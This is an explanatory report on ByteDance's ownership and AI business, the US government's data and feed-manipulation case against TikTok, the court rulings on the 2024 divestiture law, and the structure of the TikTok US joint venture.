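# ByteDance, TikTok and AI: US political risk and how Chinese-owned AI firms manage it

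## What is ByteDance, and why does its ownership matter to Washington?

ByteDance is a private internet company based in Beijing. It owns the short-video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and is now one of China's largest developers of artificial intelligence. Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded it in 2012. Their first hit was the news aggregator Toutiao; Douyin followed in 2016 and TikTok a year later, according to *China's ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S* (Gordon, 2025). US officials have treated the company's Chinese ownership as a national-security problem since 2019. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American owners took over TikTok's US business, leaving ByteDance with a stake of less than 20 per cent. US officials now also have questions about the company's access to American chips and AI models.

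ByteDance built its fortune on the recommendation algorithm, the machine-learning system that chooses which videos or products each user sees. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruling that upheld the law on TikTok's sale, describes how TikTok's algorithm works. It selects a pool of candidate videos, then scores and ranks them by how appealing the user is likely to find each one, using data about the videos and the user's past behaviour. ByteDance wrote the original code, and at the time of the ruling a global team that included Chinese engineers was still developing it. An algorithm like this needs a running record of what people do, and whoever operates it decides what they see. US officials have therefore warned for years that Beijing could obtain Americans' data or adjust the feed to meddle in American affairs.

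### Who owns it, and who controls it

ByteDance Ltd., the company at the top of the ownership chain, is legally a Cayman Islands company, not a Chinese one. Investors from outside China, including the American firm General Atlantic, hold roughly 60 per cent of it. Employees hold about a fifth, and the founders and Chinese investors hold about another fifth. These figures are approximate; the court put Zhang's own holding at 21 per cent.

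China tightly regulates who may invest in internet companies, so Zhang held most of the shares in the Chinese-registered company himself and set up companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands to take in foreign money (The Wire China, *Who Really Owns ByteDance*, 2020). TikTok is in a separate branch of the corporate structure. When the court ruled, ByteDance Ltd. owned TikTok Ltd., which owned TikTok LLC, which owned TikTok Inc., the California company that served American users. ByteDance published a chart of its corporate entities in March 2023, days before TikTok's chief executive was due to face questions from lawmakers in Washington (Oreskovic, 2023).

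The Chinese state has owned 1 per cent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the group's main domestic subsidiary, since April 2021, when a state-owned firm took the stake and a government official, Wu Shugang, joined the subsidiary's board. ByteDance kept the other 99 per cent, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*. The subsidiary has since changed its name to Beijing Douyin Information Service. Investors call such a holding a "golden share" because it carries far greater rights than its size would suggest. The extent of those rights is hard to establish in this case, but the Financial Times has reported that Wu has a say over business strategy, a claim repeated in The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*.

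Why Beijing wanted the stake is also unclear. Sayari (2026), a firm that traces ownership through corporate records, cites media reports that describe it as a response to the Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok. The dates don't fit that explanation well. According to a Reuters report cited by The China Project, the two sides agreed on the share in late 2019, but Trump did not order a divestiture until August 2020. American pressure had already begun in 2019, however, when the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of US businesses for security risk, sent ByteDance questions about its acquisition of Musical.ly, the lip-syncing app that it merged into TikTok. The state's share is in the domestic company, not in the Cayman parent or TikTok.

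For Washington, counting shares does not settle the matter. In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, the 2024 divestiture law for short, which required ByteDance to divest TikTok's US business or see the app barred from US app stores and hosting. A foreign adversary is a country that US law lists as hostile for the purpose in hand. This law's list is China, Russia, Iran and North Korea; other laws have other lists, and China is on all of them. An entity is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if any one of these is true:

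- it is a foreign person or company with its domicile, headquarters, principal place of business or legal registration in a listed country;
- such persons or companies own at least 20 per cent of it, directly or indirectly;
- it is subject to the direction or control of such a person or company.

Registration in the Cayman Islands therefore helps ByteDance very little. The US government places its headquarters in China, while ByteDance acknowledges only that it has significant operations there. Zhang's 21 per cent stake is just over the ownership threshold, but it counts only if he is domiciled in a listed country, whatever his nationality. The threshold also explains the size of the stake ByteDance kept in the joint venture. Nobody had to resolve these questions for TikTok, because Congress named both ByteDance and TikTok in the statute.

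The government's better argument was about how the company runs. One of TikTok's witnesses told the D.C. Circuit that the US app was "highly integrated" with the global one, and the global one with ByteDance. The government believed that TikTok would try to comply if Beijing asked it to manipulate what Americans saw. Having a majority of foreign shareholders offers little protection against that, because their claim on the profits doesn't remove Chinese officials' authority over the engineers and operating companies in Beijing. Chinese intelligence law strengthens that authority.

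### The AI business

Seed is ByteDance's research division for foundation models, which are large AI models trained on a broad range of text, images or video and then adapted to many products. Wu Yonghui, who spent 17 years at Google and contributed to its Gemini models, joined in February 2025 to lead Seed's foundational research, according to Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026).

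The best-known product is Doubao, a chatbot for the Chinese market that ByteDance launched in August 2023. The models behind it share its name. Doubao had 157 million monthly users when Gordon wrote about it in December 2025. The research firm QuestMobile counted 382 million in its ranking for the first half of 2026, compared with 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). By September QuestMobile's count was 419 million, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). The average user spent only about 132 minutes on Doubao that month, down 7.8 per cent in a quarter and slightly less than DeepSeek's users spent on DeepSeek.

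Doubao is called Dola outside China, and ByteDance hopes to repeat TikTok's success with Dola and its other AI products. Alex Zhu, a co-founder of Musical.ly, heads the Doubao team. ByteDance also makes Seedance, a video generator whose second version drew wide attention in February 2026. The company sells models and computing to other businesses through two cloud arms, Volcano Engine in China and BytePlus abroad.

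All this takes an enormous amount of hardware. Training a model means setting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by passing huge amounts of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months. Answering a question with the finished model takes far less computing, but the total grows with every question. The Star's *All-in on AI* reported that by February 2026 Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens (small units of text) a day. Google's latest figure at the time, from October 2025, worked out at about 43 trillion a day. ByteDance now uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, most of it rented from other operators, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026).

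Published figures for ByteDance's AI spending went out of date within months. The most widely circulated figure for 2026, about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), comes from a preliminary plan. Caixin reported that more than half of it was for chips, with 20 billion yuan for improving language models and their applications and 5 billion for research and for hiring specialists. By May the plan had passed 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), partly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). In August people familiar with the company told Bloomberg that it was considering $70 billion of capital spending for the year, more than twice the 2025 total, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027, as relayed in 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). These figures come from leaks about plans and may not all cover the same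 things, so I would trust the upward trend more than any single number.

AI spending is already reducing ByteDance's net profit, which fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 even though revenue rose by around 30 per cent, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

In October 2026 ByteDance also created a separate department for AI safety, called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with human goals and safety requirements. According to an internal email reported in 财经网's *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), the department is led by Yan Lin, who reports to Wu Yonghui, and absorbs the former Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team. Its work ranges from the safety of AI agents to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seed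 then advertised ten research posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams and said it would seek independent testing, as AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported. The state-backed newspaper The Paper called it the first standalone department of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab. So far the public evidence consists of an email and a job advertisement. Even a very good safety team would not address Washington's main objection to ByteDance, which is about who can give the company orders.

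### How political risk reaches an AI developer

Political risk is the chance that a government's decision, rather than the market, will make a company lose customers, suppliers, assets or funding. ByteDance halted the global launch of Seedance 2.0 in March 2026 after Hollywood objected to videos that used its characters, but this was not political risk, because an American developer could have faced the same copyright complaint. For an AI developer, the four possible losses from political risk are users, chips, suppliers of models and cloud services, and capital.

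TikTok is the standard example of how political risk can deprive a company of users. The 2024 divestiture law imposes heavy penalties on app stores and hosting providers that keep a prohibited app available. TikTok had about 170 million monthly users in the United States when the court ruled. Gordon cites estimates of about $15 billion in US revenue out of $155 billion in total, so less money was at stake than the number of users might suggest. But ByteDance is becoming more dependent on foreign markets, which supplied more than 30 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from about 25 per cent in 2024, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). Losing access to the American market would do little harm to Doubao, whose users are Chinese, but more to Dola and Seedance.

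US export controls on chips would be a problem for ByteDance even if TikTok had never existed. An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules, and its rules on advanced chips target China's AI computing in general. They affect ByteDance strongly because it was Nvidia's largest Chinese customer in 2024. Beijing can also block chip imports. In May 2026, Feng reported, Washington had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing had not yet let Chinese companies import it. ByteDance was meanwhile spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips, which reduces its exposure to Washington and pleases Beijing.

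A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, and one whose own models fall short can pay to use a competitor's. Suppliers of cloud services and models are therefore a separate channel of political risk. ByteDance has invested in data centres in Southeast Asia and Latin America, but several US rules apply based on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a subsidiary abroad does not necessarily escape them. American developers also worry that access to their models allows distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, not its parameters. Access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, is much harder to cut off because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever a government later decides. Alibaba and Moonshot AI, two of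 ByteDance's Chinese competitors, often release their models this way.

American political pressure on ByteDance is hardest to see in the company's access to capital. Its public listing has long been delayed, so it depends on profits, private investors and banks. By mid-August 2026, banks had offered more than $30 billion for a loan that had started at $20 billion, 鞭牛士 reported. The final size, made public in early September, was $29.6 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). Two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan, coordinated the deal. The opening margin was 0.68 percentage points over the benchmark dollar rate, down from 0.85 on the company's previous offshore loan. The deal is good evidence that American politics has not cut ByteDance off from dollar lending, but weaker evidence that lenders think the political risk is small.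 A company that earns $20 billion in six months could probably repay a three-year loan even without its American revenue. Buyers of its shares would have no repayment date to count on, and a public listing would show how much they discount the shares for political risk.

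## What does the US government fear from TikTok, and what is the evidence?

In its Supreme Court brief defending the 2024 divestiture law, the US government (2024) described two separate fears about TikTok: that a foreign adversary would collect Americans' data in bulk, and that it would covertly manipulate content. The D.C. Circuit had already held that either fear was enough to justify the law.

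Both arguments mix claims about what Chinese officials and ByteDance's staff can do, given the law and the way the company's systems work, with claims about what they have done or would do if the occasion arose. The public evidence that they have these capabilities is good, and there is solid evidence that some ByteDance staff abused their access. The public evidence does not show that Beijing has used TikTok against Americans.

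### The argument about data

The argument runs as follows:

1. TikTok collects information about Americans that a foreign intelligence service would find useful.
2. ByteDance staff in China can get at that information.
3. Chinese law obliges ByteDance to give it to the authorities on request and to keep the request secret.
4. Beijing would make such a request, and ByteDance would comply.

Everything here except the last step concerns capability.

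TikTok's own privacy policy largely supports the claim about what the app collects. According to the D.C. Circuit, the policy covers browsing history, keystroke patterns, messages and approximate location, and allows for faceprints and voiceprints. TikTok replied that the government was exaggerating. The current American app does not use GPS, and it reads a phone's contact list only if the user agrees. But a user who agrees may share the names, job titles and photographs of people who have never installed TikTok, and the FBI pointed out that some of them will work for the government or its intelligence agencies.

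In an executive order of August 2020, Donald Trump said Beijing might use TikTok's data on Americans to track federal employees, build dossiers for blackmail and spy on companies. The FBI later said the data could also improve China's artificial intelligence. US officials told the court that Chinese hackers had taken personnel records from the federal government and financial data on 147 million Americans, and had almost certainly taken health data on nearly 80 million. These thefts are good evidence that Beijing wants Americans' data, but they also show that it can get a great deal without TikTok.

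The part of the US argument that rests on Chinese law applies to every company based in China, including AI developers. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". This translation comes from a paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted TikTok banned, included in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the record* (2023). The National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and companies to support the security authorities, and US officials read the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 as giving the state full access to Chinese companies' data. David Newman of the Justice Department told the court that these laws, along with those on terrorism and counter-espionage, also forbid people from revealing that the state has asked for help.

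How far the duty extends is debatable, because Article 7 applies "according to the law", which leaves its limits to other statutes and to the officials who interpret them. TikTok has said that data stored outside China is not subject to Chinese law, that it has never given user data to the Chinese government and that it would refuse if asked. However, Kevin Vorndran, then head of counter-intelligence at the FBI, told the court that Beijing controls companies more often through informal pressure than through legal orders. If he is right, the wording of Article 7 matters less than whether a company in Beijing can safely refuse. The Heritage paper similarly argues that an American company that objects to a government demand can turn to independent courts and a free press, while a Chinese company has nothing comparable.

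### What staff in China could see, and what they did with it

In June 2022 BuzzFeed News published an investigation by Emily Baker-White, based on leaked audio from more than 80 internal TikTok meetings. It quoted 14 statements by nine employees about American users' data being accessed from China, according to The Independent's *TikTok employees in China have secret access to US user data*. They described this access as running from September 2021 to January 2022. "Everything is seen in China," said a member of TikTok's Trust and Safety department. A director called an engineer in Beijing a "Master Admin" with access to everything.

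The recordings also cast doubt on what TikTok had told Congress. In October 2021 a TikTok executive testified under oath that a security team based in the United States decided who could see American users' data. But in the recordings, eight employees described cases in which American staff had to ask colleagues in China where the data was going, because they lacked the permission and knowledge to find out themselves. An outside consultant complained that almost all the internal tools seemed to contain "some backdoor" to user data.

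Baker-White's article, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee put on record, reports that in most cases on the tapes, staff in China were opening American data as part of Project Texas, TikTok's plan to keep protected US data on servers run by the American company Oracle and out of reach from China. Many retellings omit this. Engineers had to trace the data flows before they could stop them. The tapes are therefore strong evidence that employees in China could open Americans' records, but they provide little evidence about spying. On the day Baker-White's article came out, TikTok announced that it had moved its American user data to Oracle's servers, according to Gizmodo's *TikTok Leak Alleges User Data Isn’t Private*. It still kept backups in its own data centres in the United States and Singapore.

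The clearest known case of abuse came from ByteDance's search for the source of the leak. In October 2022, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Data privacy concerns over TikTok parent company ByteDance*, Forbes reported that ByteDance's Internal Audit and Risk Control department had planned to use TikTok to monitor the locations of particular Americans. In December ByteDance conceded that staff had used the app to track at least two US journalists. According to the Heritage paper, employees in China approved the scheme, known internally as Project Raven, which was probably meant to identify employees who had talked to BuzzFeed. The staff used IP addresses, which identify an internet connection and give only a rough location.

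Nobody has shown that the Chinese state had any part in tracking the reporters. An expert witness for TikTok told the D.C. Circuit that insiders at Google, Meta and Uber had also misused data, which is true and shows that the problem is not unique to ByteDance. But the ByteDance department that tracked the reporters was the one that investigated misconduct, which makes it hard to rely on the company's internal controls. The department's head, Song Ye, worked in Beijing and reported directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo.

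More allegations came in 2024, when former employees told journalists that TikTok staff shared Americans' data on internal messaging systems that colleagues in China could access, and that TikTok's US company had several times approved sending data to China. A House committee also listed press reports that Chinese agents had inspected TikTok's internal platform. Such inspections, if they happened, would be much closer to what Washington fears, but the D.C. Circuit noted that its decision did not depend on these public reports.

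### The Irish decision

The most detailed public examination of TikTok's data flows to China took place in Ireland and concerned Europeans' data. EU privacy law allows a company to send personal data abroad only if the data will be about as well protected there as at home. On 2 May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), TikTok's lead privacy regulator in the EU, fined the company €530 million, of which €485 million was for unlawful transfers to China and €45 million for failing to tell users about them. The commission also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it complied with the law within six months.

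These "transfers" were mainly employees in China remotely opening records stored in Singapore and the United States. TikTok had to show that Chinese law protected the records to a standard essentially equivalent to Europe's. But its own legal assessment identified ways in which Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law, fell short. TikTok argued that those laws did not apply to data that staff merely viewed from China. The commission found that the company had not adequately checked. Because the burden of proof was on TikTok, the commission did not have to establish that any Chinese official had seen a record.

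TikTok also damaged its own credibility. Throughout the inquiry, it told the commission that it stored no European data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had stored a limited amount there, which it had discovered two months earlier. It said it had since deleted the data.

TikTok appealed. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law, but set aside the corrective orders and sent the question back to the commission, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026). It did so because the commission should have considered another expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures made no difference to the remedy. The judge dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June. By then the commission was reconsidering the ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission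 reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026), and TikTok could keep transferring data in the meantime.

Ireland's High Court let the transfers continue during the appeal, calling the risk to users limited and temporary and the damage to TikTok from a suspension nearly impossible to quantify. Ireland's Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, RTÉ reported. Still, the case supports Washington's claim about access better than the leaked tapes do, because it is more recent and TikTok had a full chance to answer the evidence. The case also indicates the scale of that access, since a suspension would have cut off thousands of employees in China from European data, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*.

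### The argument about the feed

The manipulation argument has a similar form:

1. ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, write the code that decides which videos people see.
2. Beijing can put pressure on ByteDance through the law, its regulators and the Communist Party committee inside the company.
3. Outsiders would struggle to tell a political change to the algorithm from a commercial one.
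4. Beijing would ask for such a change, and ByteDance would try to make it.

Again, only the last step is about conduct. The argument is also narrower than critics sometimes suppose. The government objected to secret control by Beijing, not to Chinese propaganda as such, and named Taiwan as a subject on which Beijing might want to use that control. The D.C. Circuit observed that after a sale Americans could still post and watch as much Chinese propaganda as they liked.

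TikTok hardly disputed the point about the code. It objected to the government's description of the recommendation algorithm as "based in China", because the American version ran on Oracle's servers. But its own witnesses said ByteDance would remain in complete control of developing the source code, and the court thought this mattered more than where the servers were.

One possible channel for pressure on ByteDance is its internal party committee, which had at least 138 members in the Beijing office in 2022, including senior managers, and was led by the company's chief editor. Chinese officials describe such committees as mainly social, but US intelligence officials told the court that some had begun to influence hiring and other business decisions. Regulators have shown their power over ByteDance more openly. In April 2018 they criticised two of its Chinese apps for vulgar content and had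 them temporarily removed from app stores. ByteDance closed one of them permanently. Zhang Yiming publicly apologised, saying that technology must follow socialist core values, and the company promised to hire 4,000 more people to monitor content. TikTok's expert objected that all this happened inside China, under Chinese law. The episode is good evidence that ByteDance gives way quickly at home, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a foreign app.

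Some of the evidence does concern audiences abroad. In September 2019 The Guardian reported on leaked documents about how TikTok censored videos that might displease Beijing. The Heritage paper lists Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence among the censored subjects. In 2022 former ByteDance employees alleged that the company had promoted pro-China stories to American readers of TopBuzz, its former news app, and suppressed unfavourable ones. If they are right, ByteDance has already done to Americans, on a smaller scale, what US officials feared from TikTok. But their allegations concern a different product and don't establish whether any Chinese official gave an order.

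### Measuring the feed from outside

Researchers have tried to detect manipulation by comparing TikTok with its competitors. The best-known attempt, which intelligence officials cited in court, came from the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), an American group that studies online manipulation. In December 2023 it counted posts with selected hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Instagram had more users, so NCRI expected 1.5 to 2 times as many posts there on any given subject. Pop-culture hashtags averaged about that ratio. Hashtags about the Uyghurs, however, were about 11 times as common on Instagram, and those about Tibet about 37 times. Subjects that suited Beijing were unusually common on TikTok.

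A gap of 37 to 1 is roughly 20 times what the researchers expected, but there are good reasons to doubt that it measures what TikTok's algorithm does. The count covered each platform's whole existence. Instagram dates from 2010 and TikTok's international version from 2017, so a cause that people mostly posted about in the early 2010s would be scarce on TikTok even if the company never manipulated the feed. Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this criticism soon after the study appeared. He also pointed out that TikTok's users are younger and may care about different things. Comparing the results with popular-culture hashtags corrects for the overall size of the two platforms, but not for differences in their age or users' interests.

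TikTok's expert witness also objected that the researchers used worldwide totals to draw conclusions about what Americans see, without allowing for differences in where each app is popular or available. The witness added that the researchers did not explain how they chose their hashtags, and that they counted posts instead of views, although a government that wanted to hide a subject would care about how many people watched the videos. A low count could mean either that TikTok had removed posts or that users had never made them.

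The witness offered the hashtag #spyballoon as a counterexample, presumably referring to the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. It had 8,238 posts on TikTok and 9,767 on Instagram, a ratio of about 1.2. The comparison is useful because the subject embarrassed Beijing and arose when both platforms were well established. It fits the idea that much of the gap on Tibet exists because Instagram is older than TikTok. But it is a single hashtag, and the witness was working for TikTok.

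Soon after the study came out, TikTok removed the search function that the researchers had used, which they saw as an attempt to hide the evidence. TikTok's witness replied that the function was a tool for advertisers, and that approved academics could still search hashtags through a separate research service. The study is best treated as grounds for further research. A better test would compare how often each platform shows matched videos to similar new accounts in the same country over the same weeks.

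### What officials told the court

The government's main evidence in the D.C. Circuit came from three officials: Newman, Vorndran and Casey Blackburn, an assistant director of national intelligence. Blackburn wrote that the intelligence agencies had "no information" that Beijing had coerced ByteDance or TikTok into covertly manipulating what Americans saw. The court noted the government's concession that it had no specific intelligence that this had happened or was happening.

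Blackburn claimed in his declaration that intelligence reporting showed ByteDance and TikTok's global business had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. The supporting examples are blacked out in the public version. Officials relied partly on this alleged censorship in other countries to predict that TikTok would comply with such demands in the United States too. The judges found it striking that TikTok never directly denied having manipulated content at Beijing's direction.

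The lack of American cases may mean that Beijing never asked, or that it asked and the US government failed to notice. Vorndran said that the FBI would find it difficult to tell whether a video had reached users because of an ordinary commercial setting or a secret political one. That makes the lack of evidence less reassuring and the accusation very hard for TikTok to disprove.

At least one of the government's claims went beyond its source. Its brief cited a January 2023 Forbes article to support the claim that employees in China had abused "heating", TikTok's term for manually boosting a video to reach a set number of views. TikTok's expert pointed out that the article did not say the employees were in China. They had broken company rules by boosting their own videos and those of people they knew. Heating does support the government's claim about capability, because it shows that staff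 can push a chosen video to a large audience.

### Objections and replies

TikTok's defenders argue that Beijing does not need the app, because data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information, offer much of the same data. Baker-White made this point in her BuzzFeed article, and it is a good objection to treating TikTok as a unique source. The government replied that Congress had passed another law alongside the 2024 divestiture law to limit foreign adversaries' access to brokers' data, and the D.C. Circuit added that Congress may deal with its most pressing concern first. Also, a broker sells records it has already collected, whereas someone inside TikTok could look up a chosen person and keep watching them, as ByteDance's auditors did with the journalists.

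American platforms shape their feeds too. Facebook favours posts that attract comments, and X gives priority to replies from paying subscribers. American ownership doesn't keep foreign governments out either. Facebook estimated that about 150 million users of Facebook and Instagram saw posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016. X restricted some posts in Turkey before the country's 2023 election, after the Turkish government threatened to shut the service down. These examples weaken any claim that manipulation is a specifically Chinese danger. But in the Russian case, Facebook could investigate what an outsider had done and publish an estimate of its reach. If a platform's owner were altering the feed on a government's orders, the manipulation would be harder to expose, because the people best placed to discover it would be hiding it.

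Secret evidence is a more serious problem for the government. In July 2024, TikTok's spokesman Alex Haurek said, "The government has never put forth proof of its claims," and accused officials of hiding behind secret information (The Washington Times, 2024). The D.C. Circuit found persuasive evidence in the public record, so its ruling did not depend on documents that TikTok could not see. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Even so, the government gave no public example to support its most damaging claim about TikTok's conduct, that it had censored content abroad at Beijing's request. TikTok chose not to issue a general denial, but it could not have responded to specific cases without knowing what they were.

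The government argues that waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Nobody can get data back once an intelligence service has copied it. A change to the feed during a crisis over Taiwan might have its effect within days, well before investigators could explain it. The court accepted this reasoning and said that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize" before acting. It had to find only that the government's prediction was a reasonable judgement to which judges should give weight, not that Beijing had manipulated TikTok in the United States.

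Taken alone, this argument would justify action against almost any Chinese company that holds data about Americans or influences what they read, since all are subject to the same laws. The case against TikTok was stronger because the app had a vast American audience, ByteDance controlled the code behind its feed, and people in China had accessed data in ways that contradicted some of the company's assurances. After years of negotiations, officials also did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises. The judges called their conclusion "fact-bound", so the government would have more to prove if it brought the same two arguments against another company.

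## How was TikTok's American business split off, and what did ByteDance keep?

A joint venture took charge of the American TikTok app's user data, content moderation and feed on 22 January 2026, and ByteDance kept a 19.9 per cent stake in the venture. ByteDance also still owns the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses to the venture, and still runs TikTok's advertising and shopping in the United States. People disagree about whether the 2024 divestiture law permits all this, and much depends on how they read a clause about "cooperation".

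### From a takeover review to a new law

CFIUS began asking about ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly in 2019, and in August 2020 Trump issued two orders. One used emergency economic powers to forbid certain transactions with ByteDance, but federal judges blocked it before it took effect because it went beyond those powers. The other, dated 14 August, concerned the Musical.ly purchase and required ByteDance to give up everything it used to run TikTok in the United States, along with American users' data. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the D.C. Circuit paused the case so that the new Biden administration could look for a solution short of a sale. Talks ran through 2021 and 2022, until officials decided that ByteDance's proposed security agreement would not reduce the risk enough.

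Congress then wrote a law for the purpose. The House passed it 352 to 65 in March 2024, and the Senate passed it 79 to 18 in April as part of a package that included aid for Israel and Ukraine.

### What the law requires

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118-50* (2024) names ByteDance and TikTok, and covers any website or app that either company operates, directly or through a company it owns or controls. The law therefore applied to ByteDance's video editor CapCut and lifestyle app Lemon8 on the same day as TikTok, although nobody had made a finding about either app.

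Adding another company's app takes longer. A foreign adversary must control the company, and the app must let people create accounts, post content and view other people's posts. It must also have had more than a million monthly users in at least two of the previous three months. Sites mainly for product, business or travel reviews are exempt. This definition describes social media, and it fits an AI chatbot much less well. The president must then:

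1. publish a notice proposing to designate the app;
2. send Congress a public report, with a classified annex, that describes the specific threat and the assets that the owner would have to sell;
3. wait at least 30 days before formally determining that the app is a significant threat to national security.

The prohibition starts 270 days after that determination. Joe Biden delegated the president's powers under the law to the Attorney General in July 2024. Trump revoked the delegation in September 2025 in the same executive order that approved the TikTok deal, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (White House, 2025).

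The prohibition applies to the companies that an app depends on, not to its users. App stores may not distribute, maintain or update the app for people in the United States, and hosting companies, including cloud providers, may not supply the services that keep it running there. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result of the violation, or $850 billion for an app with 170 million users. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and the Justice Department's National Security Division handles enforcement, according to the department's *Foreign Adversary Apps*.

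The owner can avoid the law's restrictions through a qualified divestiture, which requires the president to make two findings after consulting other agencies. The first is that the sale would end foreign-adversary control. A stake of 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent ownership test, does not guarantee this, because "direction or control" by other means also counts. The second is that the sale rules out "any operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls, including cooperation in operating a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

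### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The government did not dispute that a sale within 270 days was commercially impossible, so in practice TikTok faced a ban. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and unanimously upheld the law a week later, two days before the prohibition took effect. The justices said their decision should be read narrowly because they had had so little time.

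American courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that burden speech. If a law targets speech for its content, it faces strict scrutiny: the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny. It survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The D.C. Circuit had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law anyway. The Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny, for these reasons:

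1. The law regulates who controls a company, which might not be a First Amendment matter at all. The justices left that open and assumed that the amendment applied.
2. The prohibition does not depend on what people post, and TikTok could not escape it by changing its content. Keeping Americans' data away from China is also a reason that has nothing to do with content.
3. TikTok accepted that this interest was important. It argued only that Beijing was unlikely to use TikTok for spying when it had better means. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction, even if China had not yet used its influence over ByteDance to get the data.
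4. The law does not go much further than it needs to, because TikTok can carry on after a qualified divestiture. Under intermediate scrutiny the government does not have to pick the mildest measure available.

The justices did not rule on the government's other argument, about manipulation of the feed. TikTok said that this fear was about content and so should trigger strict scrutiny. The justices replied that Congress would have passed the law to protect data alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that they had not endorsed the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. He also doubted that the law was content-neutral, but thought that the danger to Americans' data was a compelling reason for it. Of the government's two arguments, the Supreme Court has therefore accepted only data protection as a ground for forcing a sale.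 The justices added that a law against any other platform would need its own inquiry.

The Supreme Court also had to explain why a law about data should forbid cooperation over an algorithm. The government said ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm in China and had refused to stop. The Court accepted that as a sufficient reason, and so treated the ban on cooperation as a protection for data. That reading later helped the people who designed the TikTok deal.

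### A year without enforcement

TikTok was unavailable in the United States for several hours when the deadline arrived. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law until 5 April. He moved the date to 19 June, then to 17 September, then to 16 December. On 25 September he approved the outline of a deal and gave the parties 120 more days, until 23 January 2026. They closed the deal on 22 January.

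The law allows one extension of at most 90 days, and only if the president certifies to Congress that binding agreements for a sale are in place. In his orders, Trump instead left the prohibition in force and told prosecutors not to enforce it. In the September order, he acknowledged that the prohibition had taken effect on 19 January, but told the Attorney General to assure app stores and hosting companies in writing that they had not broken the law.

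The two statements seem to contradict each other. The companies that kept TikTok available were relying on a government promise while the law remained unchanged, and they risked a later Attorney General disagreeing.

### Who owns and runs what

Oracle, the American private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX are the joint venture's managing investors, and each owns 15 per cent. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own 30.1 per cent. ByteDance itself owns 19.9 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for other new investors. Michael Dell's investment firm has also invested, according to AP's *TikTok finalizes deal to create US entity and retrain algorithm, avoiding ban* (2026).

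ByteDance and its existing backers therefore hold exactly half. The venture describes itself as majority American, but the new American investors hold at most 35 per cent. The description is accurate only if Americans also hold a good part of the existing backers' 30.1 per cent, which is plausible because ByteDance has always had large American shareholders. There is very little margin on the Chinese side, however. The law adds together the stakes of everyone based in a foreign-adversary country, so another 0.1 per cent in Chinese hands, even held indirectly, would bring the total to 20 per cent.

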